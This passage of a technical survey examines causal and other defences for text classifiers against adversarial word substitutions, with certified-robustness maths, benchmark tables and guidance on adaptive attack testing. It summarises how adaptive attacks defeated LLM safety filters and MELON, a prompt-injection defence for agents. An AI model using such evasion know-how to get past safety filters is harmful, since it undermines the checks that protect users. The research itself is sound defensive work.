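The proof of robustness combines Cohen's theorem, which holds for any f, with interval bounds calculated from the encoder's weights. Together they show that the label cannot change if R̂ ≤ R. The proof uses neither N nor the arrows of the graph, so the certificate would be just as valid if style had no influence on labels, or if the arrow from text to label pointed the other way, as it may well do for reviews. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* summarises the theory differently, saying that a classifier with Gaussian noise is robust because it models the interventional distribution.

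A valid certificate therefore doesn't support the causal interpretation. That interpretation depends on the noise behaving like a confounder, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't.

A confounder has a distribution in the world, and the adjustment depends on it. In the earlier example, 20% of reviewers were professionals and the adjusted chance of a negative review was 46%. If half had been professionals, it would have been 55%. In CISS, the designer chooses the noise distribution p(n) and can rescale it, which isn't possible with a real population of writing styles. Zhao and colleagues varied σ from 0.5 to 4, and certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.14% and 90.47%. As they point out, this is a practical advantage, because other smoothing methods need careful tuning of the noise. CISS certifies a text when R̂/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p), so if σ becomes eight times as large, the encoder can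 learn to produce numbers eight times as large and nothing else has to change.

The noise is also not a confounder, because a confounder has to affect both the text and the label, and the program draws the noise afresh each time, independently of both. When n is independent of x, p(n | x) equals p(n), so the formulas for observing x and for setting x give the same result. A predictor that received the text and the noise separately would learn to ignore the noise, and its average would be the ordinary p(y | x). CISS's classifier receives only their sum and cannot separate them, so it learns a blurred version of p(y | x).

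Blurring affects both spurious and genuine features. In the earlier table, 60% of reviews with jargon were negative, compared with 42% of those without. Suppose one of the encoder's outputs records whether a review contains jargon. With little noise, a classifier that used only this output would still predict about 60% and 42%. With enough noise to hide the output, both predictions would move to 46%, which is the right causal answer for jargon. But the same noise on an output that records the reviewer's criticisms would also pull those predictions towards 46%, which would be wrong because criticisms are a genuine feature.

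CISS distinguishes the two by its list of permitted substitutions, which enters through R̂. If the list allows plain words to replace jargon, the second loss pushes the encoder to represent both versions similarly. It does not do this for a spurious feature missing from the list, such as a director's name. Conversely, the encoder learns to treat "found" and "discovered" alike whether or not their difference has anything to do with confounding. CISS is therefore more useful than the causal argument suggests, because it can also protect against weaknesses that do not come from confounding, which that argument does not cover.

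Reducing γ, the weight on the second loss, which constrains R̂ and R, lowered certified accuracy far more than any change in the supposed distribution of the confounder. When Zhao and colleagues reduced γ from 4 to 0.25, certified accuracy fell from 90.47% to 73.38% on Yelp and from 75.25% to 48.13% on IMDB.

One can defend the causal reading by defining N as whatever the attacker can change without altering the content, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' description. The substitution list is then a crude measurement of N. But under this definition, the confounder depends on the attacker's vocabulary and need not be a common cause of anything in the training data.

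### The same graph as a front-door problem

Zhao and colleagues write their final classifier as

p(y | do(x)) = ∫∫ p(c | x) p(y | c, n) p(n) dc dn

where p(c | x) puts all its weight on the single value s(x). The text's effect passes through its content, and style is a hidden common cause of text and label. This is Pearl's front-door graph, with C as the mediator. A front-door estimate could therefore dispense with p(n) altogether and average over other training texts x′ instead. CISS already has an encoder that could supply c, but it would also need a two-input predictor and a random sample of training texts, like the front-door classifiers described earlier. The encoding would have to carry everything in the text that affects the label, including tone. And since s(x) takes one value per text, positivity would fail in the way described earlier.

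The certificate could still hold under this redesign. Cohen's theorem allows f itself to be random, so f could draw a training text x′ each time it ran, as long as the program still added Gaussian noise to s(x). The noise would then be part of the mediator rather than a substitute for the confounder.

This fits the mathematics better. If the mediator is the noisy encoding s(x) + n, every text has some chance, however small, of producing every value, which formally repairs positivity. The total variation bound from the earlier section also applies. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are R̂ apart, the distance is

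TV = 2Φ(R̂ / 2σ) − 1

which is 0.38 when R̂ and σ are both 1. An estimate of 0.90 could then fall no lower than 0.52, and an estimate of 0.80 no lower than 0.42. The first review gets a certificate and the second doesn't, as before. Cohen's bound is a little tighter (0.61 and 0.44) because it also takes account of the starting value.

One objection to machine-made paraphrases also applies to noisy encodings. The people who labelled the reviews never saw the encodings, so the exact front-door formula would again give every text the same answer. Nobody seems to have built such a system.

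### Whether the causal view guided the design

Zhao and colleagues also make the more modest claim that they used the causal view to work out how to build the system. Each of the formula's three factors corresponds to a part of CISS: p(c | x) to the encoder, p(y | c, n) to the classifier and its cross-entropy loss, and p(n) to the requirement that the noise be wide enough to cover what an attacker can do. The causal view also gave them a reason to add noise to meaning rather than to words, so they didn't have to design a separate kind of noise for each attack.

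This claim is hard to refute, because an idea can lead to a good design without being the reason the design works. But other researchers reached similar designs without the causal idea. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) had already trained and certified classifiers with Gaussian noise in the latent space of a generator, the internal numbers from which it produces an altered input. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, add noise to the representation of each word, with more noise for words whose synonyms lie further away. They did this for speed and did not compare the result with CISS. Researchers have also continued to smooth over the words themselves. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks random words, replaces them with similar ones and predicts the most frequent label.

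### Later comparisons

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compares CISS with a method that chooses a different kind of noise for each type of change. For synonym swaps, the noise makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. The table gives certified accuracy (%) for synonym swaps on 500 texts from each data set, with BERT as the classifier.

| Data set | CISS, low noise | Text-CRS, low noise | CISS, high noise | Text-CRS, high noise |
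|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85.6 | 92.8 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Amazon | 84.4 | 93.6 | 83.2 | 87.6 |
| IMDB | 84.8 | 89.6 | 84.0 | 78.8 |

They write that Text-CRS was more accurate than CISS in every setting, but the last row shows an exception. CISS's accuracy barely changes with the amount of noise, as Zhao and colleagues also found in their own test, so it has an advantage when the noise is high.

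SAFER also beat CISS in eight of the nine comparisons, which reverses the order Zhao and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is the choice of synonyms. Zhang and colleagues used SAFER's own synonym sets, while Zhao and colleagues used a longer, more interconnected list, which they say forces SAFER to connect unrelated words. The ranking of certified defences can apparently depend on which substitutions the tester allows.

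A second test used altered texts that had already fooled an undefended BERT. On IMDB, CISS certified the correct label for 25.6% of the texts altered by TextFooler, compared with 84.4% for Text-CRS. When the attacks reordered, inserted or deleted words, CISS's robust accuracy was between 24.8% and 33.0%. These results are hard to explain, because guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, and CISS had certified over 82% of unaltered IMDB reviews in the same paper. Something may have gone wrong with the IMDB model, since CISS scored 71.4% and 75.4% under TextFooler on the other two data sets.

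Zhang and colleagues also object that the CISS radius exists only in the semantic space and cannot be stated as a number of words. That is true of R, but comparing it with R̂ gives a guarantee about words that covers every combination of listed substitutions. According to *CERT-ED* (2024), which certifies against insertions, deletions and substitutions together, Text-CRS's own guarantee for such edits falls to zero for texts of more than two words.

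The comparison that bears most directly on the causal reading comes from Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT* (2023). They kept the test R̂ ≤ R but removed both the interval bounds and the causal graph. UniT adds Gaussian noise directly to BERT's word representations. For each word, it looks up the permitted replacement whose representation is furthest away. If those distances are d₁, …, dₙ, then

R̂ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²)

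This is the exact largest shift, not an overestimate. UniT also adds two terms to the training loss that reward stable representations and clear-cut predictions.

| Method | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| CISS | 88.60% | 82.47% |
| CISS with UniT's loss | 89.22% | 82.93% |
| UniT | 91.24% | 84.32% |

Most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from the new structure. On Yelp, CISS and UniT both had an ordinary accuracy of 93.9%, but UniT certified 97.2% of its correct predictions, compared to CISS's 94.4%.

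Ye and colleagues also varied how strictly CISS penalises the encoder during training. When they deliberately underestimated R̂, the bound on how far an attacker can move the encoding, accuracy on unaltered Yelp reviews rose to 96.34%, but certified accuracy fell to 0.78%. CISS was still averaging over noise, the step that supposedly performs the causal adjustment, but it certified almost nothing without a valid bound.

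They could not get CISS to train properly on data sets with fewer than about 100,000 texts, so they report no result for IMDB, which has 25,000 training reviews. Zhao and colleagues did report IMDB results, and their code is public, so the difference may lie in the training schedule. Until someone explains the difference, the Yelp figures are more dependable evidence for CISS, because two groups measured its certified accuracy on Yelp and got results within two points of each other.

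## Testing a causal defence against an attacker who knows it

CISS's certificate holds whatever an attacker knows about the system, but only for the listed word substitutions. Every other robustness figure for a causal defence depends on the attack the researchers chose. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It also needs controls, because a defence may survive for reasons other than causal adjustment.

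### What the attacker knows

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might keep secret, including the model's weights, its training data and any random numbers it draws. They think a credible test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit inputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

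- *Full access.* The attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output.
- *Scores only.* The attacker submits texts and sees a probability for each label. This is enough for a search that keeps whichever edit lowers the classifier's confidence most.
- *Labels only.* The attacker sees the final answer and nothing else.

Hiding a classifier's scores gives little protection if the defence is random. Suppose a front-door classifier draws three training reviews at random for each query and returns only a label. An attacker can submit the same text 100 times and estimate the share of "negative" labels to within about 10 percentage points, which is as useful as a score.

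Knowing a defence's design also helps the attacker. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. It runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as before. An attack that made no use of this design succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% with full knowledge of it.

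The easiest test of a defence reuses altered texts that an undefended classifier has already misclassified. This overstates protection because the attack that produced those texts stopped as soon as the label flipped, leaving them only just over the decision boundary. Suppose the undefended classifier gives an altered negative review a 0.52 probability of being positive. A second undefended classifier, trained in the same way from a different random start, might give it 0.45 and so label it correctly. If a causal defence gets 40% of such texts right, that figure should be compared with the share that a retrained, undefended copy gets right.

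### Defences that failed adaptive tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose developers had argued that they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that something in the design, such as rounding or randomness, deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. The standard search then failed to find images that would fool the classifier, although such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each design and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table shows four of the seven.

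| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image, for example by compression | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Coding colours as rows of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The last of these would have been more accurate without its new component. Adversarial training alone, which means training the model on attacked images, gave about 50% accuracy.

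By 2020, almost all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit, but that only a strong adaptive test could show it.

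Nasr and colleagues found that 12 defences for language models were weaker against adaptive attacks than first reported. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

Four of the 12 are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, so they are the most similar to the classifiers discussed here. The attack used each filter's confidence score as feedback and succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The success rates would probably be lower for film reviews, because an adversarial perturbation has to leave the correct label unchanged, whereas these attackers could write anything that worked.

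Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with over 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

None of the defences in these three studies used front-door or back-door adjustment, so the studies don't show that a causal defence would fail against an attacker who knows how it works. They are still a reason to distrust a causal defence that has been tested only against standard attacks.

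### Attacking the mediator and the average

A front-door defence adds a second model to produce the mediator, and an attacker can target that model too. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole system, including any step that processes the input first. An attacker might look for a wording that makes the rewriter drop the reviewer's main criticism, or for a text that the rewriter leaves unchanged and the classifier gets wrong.

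Athalye and colleagues studied Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found that some images the model could produce already fooled the classifier, so even a perfect cleaning step would have returned them unchanged. The actual cleaning step was imperfect and altered these images, and a different attack succeeded only 45% of the time. A rewriter for text could have the same weakness, since it may leave an adversarial sentence unchanged if the sentence is already in fluent, plain English.

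If the mediator is an internal representation, the attacker can try to make the altered text's representation match that of a text with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against several image defences. It suits front-door classifiers because, by the total variation bound, their output can change only if the mediator does.

For random defences, the attack must instead target the average probability over many random draws, because that average decides the label. Suppose an attacker wants to push the probability of "negative" below 0.50 and has two candidate edits. On a single draw, the first edit gives 0.45 and the second gives 0.58. Averaged over many draws, the first gives 0.62 and the second gives 0.48. An attacker who relies on the single draw picks the first edit and fails, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

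Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack over many random patterns, which the developers of the random resizing defence had dismissed as computationally impossible. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though an image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

They also listed five warning signs of a failing attack. One is that random guessing finds errors that a guided search misses, and another is that the attack still fails on some inputs even with no limit on the changes. In a text version of the second check, an attacker who may replace an entire review should always succeed, so any failure means that the search is faulty. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that passing all five checks does not rule out obfuscated gradients. They argue that defences based on random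 noise often owe most of their robustness to them.

Word-level searches do not use gradients, but they can fail in a similar way. If a defence returns scores that barely change until the label flips, the search has little to guide it, and a low attack success rate may be a poor measure of how many harmful edits exist.

### Isolating the causal step

Suppose a front-door defence survives a good adaptive attack. It still combines a rewriter, several candidates and a formula, any of which could be responsible. A researcher can find out by adding them one at a time. The figures in this table are invented:

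| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 94% |
| One random paraphrase | 30% |
| Ten paraphrases, majority vote | 18% |
| The same ten paraphrases, causal weighting | 15% |

The full system reduces attack success by 79 percentage points here. Rewriting accounts for 64 of those points, voting for 12 and the causal weighting for 3. A paper that reported only the first and last rows could credit the whole reduction to front-door adjustment.

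A further control keeps the averaging but uses the wrong causal graph. In the earlier "cf" poisoning example, averaging over all training texts gave a negative review a 0.05 probability of being positive. The control draws the same number of texts, but only from those that match the input in having or lacking "cf". For a negative review with the trigger, the probability rises to 1. Both versions average the same number of predictions, so only the choice of weights can explain the difference. If a real defence did equally well with the wrong weights, its robustness would not come from the adjustment.

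For back-door adjustment, the equivalent is to shuffle the recorded confounder. If randomly reassigning genders to Twitter users protected a classifier as well as the true records did, the extra features would be helping for some reason other than controlling for gender, perhaps by discouraging large word weights.

*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024), a revised version of Yu and colleagues' paper, describes a method that reverts towards standard training if the learned features lack the required properties, as Nguyen and colleagues' method for images does. A simple test is to hold the mediator fixed, substitute different training texts for x′ and record how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, the averaging has almost no effect.

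Baselines should also use as much computation as the causal defence. If the defence calls a seven-billion-parameter rewriter ten times, the baseline should call a non-causal rewriter of the same size ten times.

A defence's speed can also distort the results of an attack. An attacker with an hour gets 180,000 queries against a defence that answers in 0.02 seconds, but only 1,500 against one that takes 2.4 seconds. The slower defence will look more robust even if the two are equally easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack ten times slower does not increase robustness, so a fair test allows the same number of queries against each defence, and enough of them for the attack to stop improving.

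### Whether altered texts keep their label

In the first section's example, an attacker flipped 54 of 90 correct predictions, leaving a robust accuracy of 36%. Suppose human readers think 20 of the 54 altered texts no longer fit their original label. The attack then has 34 valid successes, and its success rate falls from 60% to 38%. Robust accuracy under this attack could be as high as 56%, but it could also be lower, because a search that rejected those 20 changes might have found valid ones. Rerunning the attack with a stricter check is therefore better than deleting the invalid cases afterwards.

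A 2023 study found that 56.5% of one set of attacks altered the meaning of the text, which suggests that invalid changes can be common. But a change in meaning doesn't always change the label. A review that calls a film "slow" instead of "long" may mean something different and still be negative, so raters need to judge the label as well as the meaning.

Raters should assign a label without seeing the original text or the classifier's output. Including unaltered texts shows how often raters disagree with the original labels even when the text hasn't changed. A random sample of 200 successful attacks is enough to estimate the share of invalid ones to within about 7 percentage points. Each defence needs its own sample, because a stronger defence may force the attacker to make more drastic edits, which are more likely to change the correct label.

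Replacing the raters with a language model is risky, because a search that optimises against a meaning checker will tend to find the cases that the checker gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues found that automatic judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the substitutions in CISS's list preserve the label. They did not use a language model to exclude implausible combinations, and they allowed any number of words to change, so some permitted versions of a review probably differ in meaning from the original. Including these versions makes certification harder than it needs to be. It also rewards a classifier for ignoring some real differences in meaning, and certified accuracy cannot be used to detect this.

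The same check applies to trigger attacks and to the defences against them. Adding "cf" to a review should not affect how people read it, but paraphrasing the review to fit a syntax trigger might. A defence that paraphrases its input can also change the text so that the original label no longer fits.

### Data with a known causal effect

The true P(y | do(x)) is unknown for real reviews, so researchers can't check a causal classifier's estimate of it. A semi-synthetic dataset solves this by combining real texts with variables that the researcher generates.

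In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) built several datasets for back-door adjustment. For one, they took 18,331 newsgroup posts and let the topic influence both an invented treatment and an invented outcome. A post about computers had an 88% chance of treatment, compared with 50% for other posts, and its topic added 0.5 to its outcome. Treatment added exactly 2. The estimation methods received the posts, treatments and outcomes, but not the topics.

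With no adjustment, the estimate was off by an average of 0.153. Adjusting for an ordinary numerical representation of each post raised the error to 0.187. Zhong and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text using a small set of active features. Comparing only posts with matching features reduced the error to 0.036 but kept only 0.29% of the treated posts, an example of the conflict between detail and overlap described earlier. The researchers could tell that the ordinary representation made the estimate worse only because they knew the true effect.

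A front-door version could start with neutral plot summaries. For each one, the program decides at random whether the imaginary reviewer is severe (U = 1), then adds a phrase of jargon (X = 1) and a sentence of criticism (M = 1) to some of the texts, with the same probabilities as in the original worked example. It draws a negative label (Y = 1) with probability

P(Y = 1 | M, U) = 0.05 + 0.3M + 0.6U

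The classifier receives the finished texts and the labels, but not U. The researcher can then break one of Pearl's conditions at a time. The table shows the effect of jargon on the chance of a negative label, in percentage points.

| Version of the data | True effect | Raw difference | Front-door formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 6 | 42 | 6 |
| Jargon also adds 5 points directly | 11 | 47 | 6 |
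| Severe reviewers also criticise more (as in the earlier example) | 6 | 49 | 22 |
| Severity does not affect jargon | 6 | 6 | 6 |

It makes sense to run the method first with the true M and then with the mediator that its encoder or rewriter produces. If only the second estimate is wrong, the error comes from the learned mediator. The last row is a control with no confounding, so causal adjustment should bring no advantage there. If a defence still beats its baseline in that row, its robustness comes from something other than the adjustment.

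In the same data, the adjustment helps against one attack and hurts against another. In the first version, adding jargon to a text without criticism raises an ordinary classifier's estimate of a negative label from 0.17 to 0.53, which flips the label. The front-door estimate given the mediator stays at 0.35. Suppose the attacker instead rewords a criticism so that the model misses it but a reader would not. If the text contains jargon, the ordinary estimate falls from 0.83 to 0.53 and the label stays negative, while the front-door estimate falls from 0.65 to 0.35 and the label flips. The causal classifier is easier to fool with this edit because it discards the evidence from jargon.

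Yu and colleagues' experiment with meaningless suffixes was a partial test of this kind, because the suffixes were designed not to affect the label.

Passing a semi-synthetic test would show that a system can recover the effect when the conditions hold, but not that real reviews meet those conditions.

### How published causal defences compare with these requirements

CISS protects best against an informed attacker. Causal Prompting has the most informative controls, though it was not designed as a defence against attackers.

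| Defence | Attack on the finished system | Control for the causal step | Do altered texts keep their label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABE | Three standard trigger attacks | Removal of each module in turn | Likely for rare words, less certain for syntax |
| *Causal Prompting* | None, only fixed altered texts | Plain majority vote, and a baseline with equal computation | Often not, because many changes reverse it |
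| Yu and colleagues | None, only planted suffixes | The same representation without averaging | Yes, the suffixes are meaningless |
| CEBERT | Random swaps and misspellings, with no search | Ordinary BERT | Doubtful for word swaps |
| CISS | Certificate for listed substitutions, plus a search | Only in later work by Ye and colleagues, who removed the graph | Assumed from the word list |

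## How causal defences compare with other defences for text

Most defences against word changes at test time make no causal claim. Researchers have compared many of these using the same attacks on the same models, but they have not compared the causal defences this way.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label the worst version of each training text correctly:

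min over θ of the average of max over x̃ of L(f_θ(x̃), y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x̃ for a permitted version of the text x, and L for the loss. Finding the worst x̃ is expensive. A search over real words takes too long to repeat for every text in every round of training, so most methods search over the numbers that represent the words instead. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), summarises the main ones. PGD (projected gradient descent) adds a small change δ to those numbers and raises the loss in several steps:

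δ ← δ + α sgn(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y))

FreeLB saves time by also using the gradients from these steps to update the model. TAVAT gives each word its own limit on δ.

The resulting numbers usually match no actual word, so the model may be practising on attacks that nobody could carry out. ASCC and DNE (Dirichlet neighbourhood ensemble), both from 2021, therefore search only among blends of a word and its synonyms:

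x_β = Σⱼ βⱼ xⱼ

The weights β are non-negative and add up to 1. A blend for "found" might be 50% "found", 30% "discovered" and 20% "located". DNE draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing 1 into random shares. Every real synonym is a blend with all the weight on one word, so a model that handled every blend would also handle every listed swap. Neither method proves that the model handles every blend. Both need the synonym list in advance, which is why *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* leaves them out of its benchmark.

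In that benchmark, training RoBERTa with PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the data set, and training it with FreeLB or TAVAT took 2.2 to 4.2 times as long. None of the three methods slows prediction.

### Guarantees from bounds and from votes

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, certified training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by eight points. The bounds also become too loose for a network as deep as BERT.

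Recent work in this line still uses small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both the slope of a network's output and the rate at which that slope changes. If Mⱼ is the steepest slope for the j-th input and Tⱼₖ the strongest curvature for inputs j and k, then

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Training penalises large values of M and T. On questions from Yahoo, certified accuracy reached 90.7%, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that limited only the slopes. Bouri and colleagues describe clean accuracy as competitive. However, the second sum looks unnecessary for the guarantee, because M limits the slope everywhere and the first sum alone is therefore a valid, tighter bound. The improvement probably comes from training smoother networks rather than from a better formula.

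Certified voting avoids the problem of depth because it treats the classifier as a black box. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give each word a set of up to 100 related words. The program makes many copies of a text, replacing every word with a random member of its set, and the most common label wins. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the copies come from a slightly different set. Let qᵢ be the share of the two sets that overlaps for the i-th word, under the worst permitted swap. The share of votes for any label can then change by at most

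1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

Suppose four words in a review have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest have an overlap of 1. The votes can shift by 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19, so a label with 70% of the votes keeps its majority. With twenty such words, the votes can shift by 0.64, which is too much for any label to be certified. SAFER can still certify long texts because it builds the sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain links 100 words or fewer, they all share the same set, and swapping them doesn't affect the vote.

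Ye, Gong and Liu certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. An undefended BERT with a clean accuracy of 91% fell to 20.1% under TextFooler. The size of the sets matters a good deal, as their tests with a smaller network on IMDB show:

| Words per set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

RanMASK takes a vote over many copies of a text, hiding random words in each copy instead of replacing them. If each copy shows the classifier only 10 of a text's 100 words, and an attacker has changed two words, about 81% of the copies contain neither changed word. The attacker can therefore shift the vote by at most about 19 percentage points, whatever the replacements are. RanMASK needs no synonym list, but the classifier has to work with a tenth of the text, which may be only two words of a short sentence.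 Text-CRS extends voting to insertions, deletions and changes of word order, and CluCERT applies voting to large language models.

### Noise and clean-up inside the model

AdvFooler, from 2024, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the model's internal representations at every prediction. It offers no guarantee. The noise is meant to mislead an attacker who compares the scores of many slightly different texts, but an attacker can submit each text several times and average the scores to reduce the effect of the noise.

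Another approach removes part of the representation. Subspace defence learns which directions carry the signal in clean texts and discards the others. Wang and colleagues do almost the reverse in a method called PURE, which removes the strongest direction. Let X be a table with one row of numbers per word, and v₁ the direction along which the rows are largest overall. PURE replaces X with

X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

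For example, take three words with the representations (4, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 0). The strongest direction is the first coordinate, and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), which are the small differences between the words. Wang and colleagues think that the dominant direction mostly reflects very common words and gives attackers a predictable target. A parameter-free attention step then combines the words into one representation of the text.

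PURE needs no attacked texts. Training takes 1.2 times as long as usual and prediction 1.1 times as long. The reason it works is less clear. On SST-2 under TextFooler, removing the dominant direction alone gives a robust accuracy of 10.3%, the attention step alone gives 16.1%, and the two together give 30.4%. PURE finds the direction with a randomised algorithm. Using an exact calculation instead lowers robust accuracy from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2, and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same. Wang and colleagues speculate that unpredictability makes attacks harder. That would be a reason for caution, because randomness can disrupt an attacker's search without removing the weakness. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew about PURE could look for changes that avoid the directions it removes, but they did not test this.

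### Current benchmark results

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for BERT on the whole SST-2 test set. The last three columns give robust accuracy in per cent. Adversarial label smoothing (ALS) trains the model to predict less extreme probabilities.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| PGD | 91.2 | 12.6 | 36.6 | 22.3 |
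| TAVAT | 90.5 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| DNE | 86.7 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 19.7 |
| SAFER | 91.8 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 14.1 |
| AdvFooler | 90.6 | 11.6 | 39.1 | 17.4 |
| ALS | 91.3 | 18.1 | 42.4 | 22.2 |
| PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |

Even the best of these defences classified fewer than a third of the sentences correctly under TextFooler. Adversarial training raised accuracy by about six points, but required extra computation. Adding copies of the training sentences that had been attacked in advance also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around three or four copies per sentence and never matched the improvement from PURE.

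SAFER's result is surprising for a method that can certify 87% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler probably uses replacements outside SAFER's list, which the certificate doesn't cover. The benchmark may also have run SAFER with a very small vote, or none. In the paper's run-time table, SAFER predicts as fast as an undefended classifier, while DNE takes three times as long. The table also lists DNE's improvement under SAFER and SAFER's under DNE, so the two rows may have been swapped. Even then, SAFER would take only three times as long as an undefended classifier, which is too short for a vote over hundreds of copies.

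*Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark paper that shares two authors with the PURE paper, had already reported a stronger result than PURE's. Again with BERT on SST-2, a method called TTSO++ reached 43.3% accuracy under TextFooler and 53.3% under TextBugger, with a clean accuracy of 91.8%. The undefended models in the two papers have similar scores, so the comparison seems fair. With DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, TTSO++ reached 56.1% and 66.2%, with a clean accuracy of 95.6%. Training took only 1.1 times as long as usual. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark but leave TTSO++ out of their comparison.

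TTSO++ changes how the model turns its raw scores into probabilities during training. It divides the scores by a temperature

T = 10 + 0.5 H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With two labels, H(p) is at most 0.69, so T only varies between 10 and 10.35. That makes TTSO++ almost the same as TTSO, an older method with a fixed temperature of 10, which scored 41.6% under TextFooler.

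Training at a high temperature may make a classifier look more robust than it is. To give a label a probability of 99% at a temperature of 10, the model must separate the two raw scores by 46. If the finished classifier then runs without the temperature, that text gets a probability of almost exactly 1. An attacker who cuts the gap from 46 to 10 has made most of the progress needed, but the probability is still 0.99995, so a search guided by probabilities can barely detect that progress. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* warns that miscalibrated models can look robust for this kind of reason and presents temperature scaling as the cure. But its tests ran both attacks at their default settings, and an attacker who rescaled the scores might do considerably better.

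Neither paper includes a causal defence. Of the defences with a comparable figure, the most similar to a causal one is ATINTER, the rewriter that makes no causal claim. Its robust accuracy of about 22% under TextFooler (BERT on SST-2, clean accuracy 92.0%) would put it between ALS and PURE.

Both papers also rely on attacks from 2021 or earlier, because the standard software library supports few later ones. A newer attack can give different results. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes an attack that keeps a pool of 60 altered versions of a text, combines the best ones and makes further replacements for up to 20 rounds. In its most successful case, the attack reduced one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% under BAE. But it changed almost twice as many words as BAE,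 and it chooses words that fit the surrounding sentence without checking that they mean the same as the original. The paper's own example replaces "grapes" with "apples". Some of the extra successes are therefore probably texts whose correct label had changed.

### Detecting altered texts

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to reject attacked texts. Older detectors need examples of attacks to train on, access to the model's internals, or a large number of queries. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, avoid all three by using ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot which words in a sentence a program had replaced. Their detector works in four steps:

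1. ELECTRA gives each word a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious words.
3. The classifier labels the text with and without the masks.
4. If its confidence in the original label changes by more than about 0.3, the detector rejects the text.

The idea is that an attacked text sits just over the boundary between two labels and depends on a few carefully chosen words. In one example, an attack caused a sports story to be classified as science and technology with a confidence of 0.63. Masking the suspicious words changed the label back to sports, with a confidence of 0.98.

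With the threshold set so that 10% of clean texts trigger a false alarm, the detector caught 97.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler on AG News, 98.5% on IMDB and 99.1% on Yelp. The undefended BERT classifiers' accuracy on clean texts was 92.5%, 99.0% and 98.3% respectively. Checking 2,444 news items took 35 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for classification alone and 384 seconds for WDR, a detector that deletes each word in turn.

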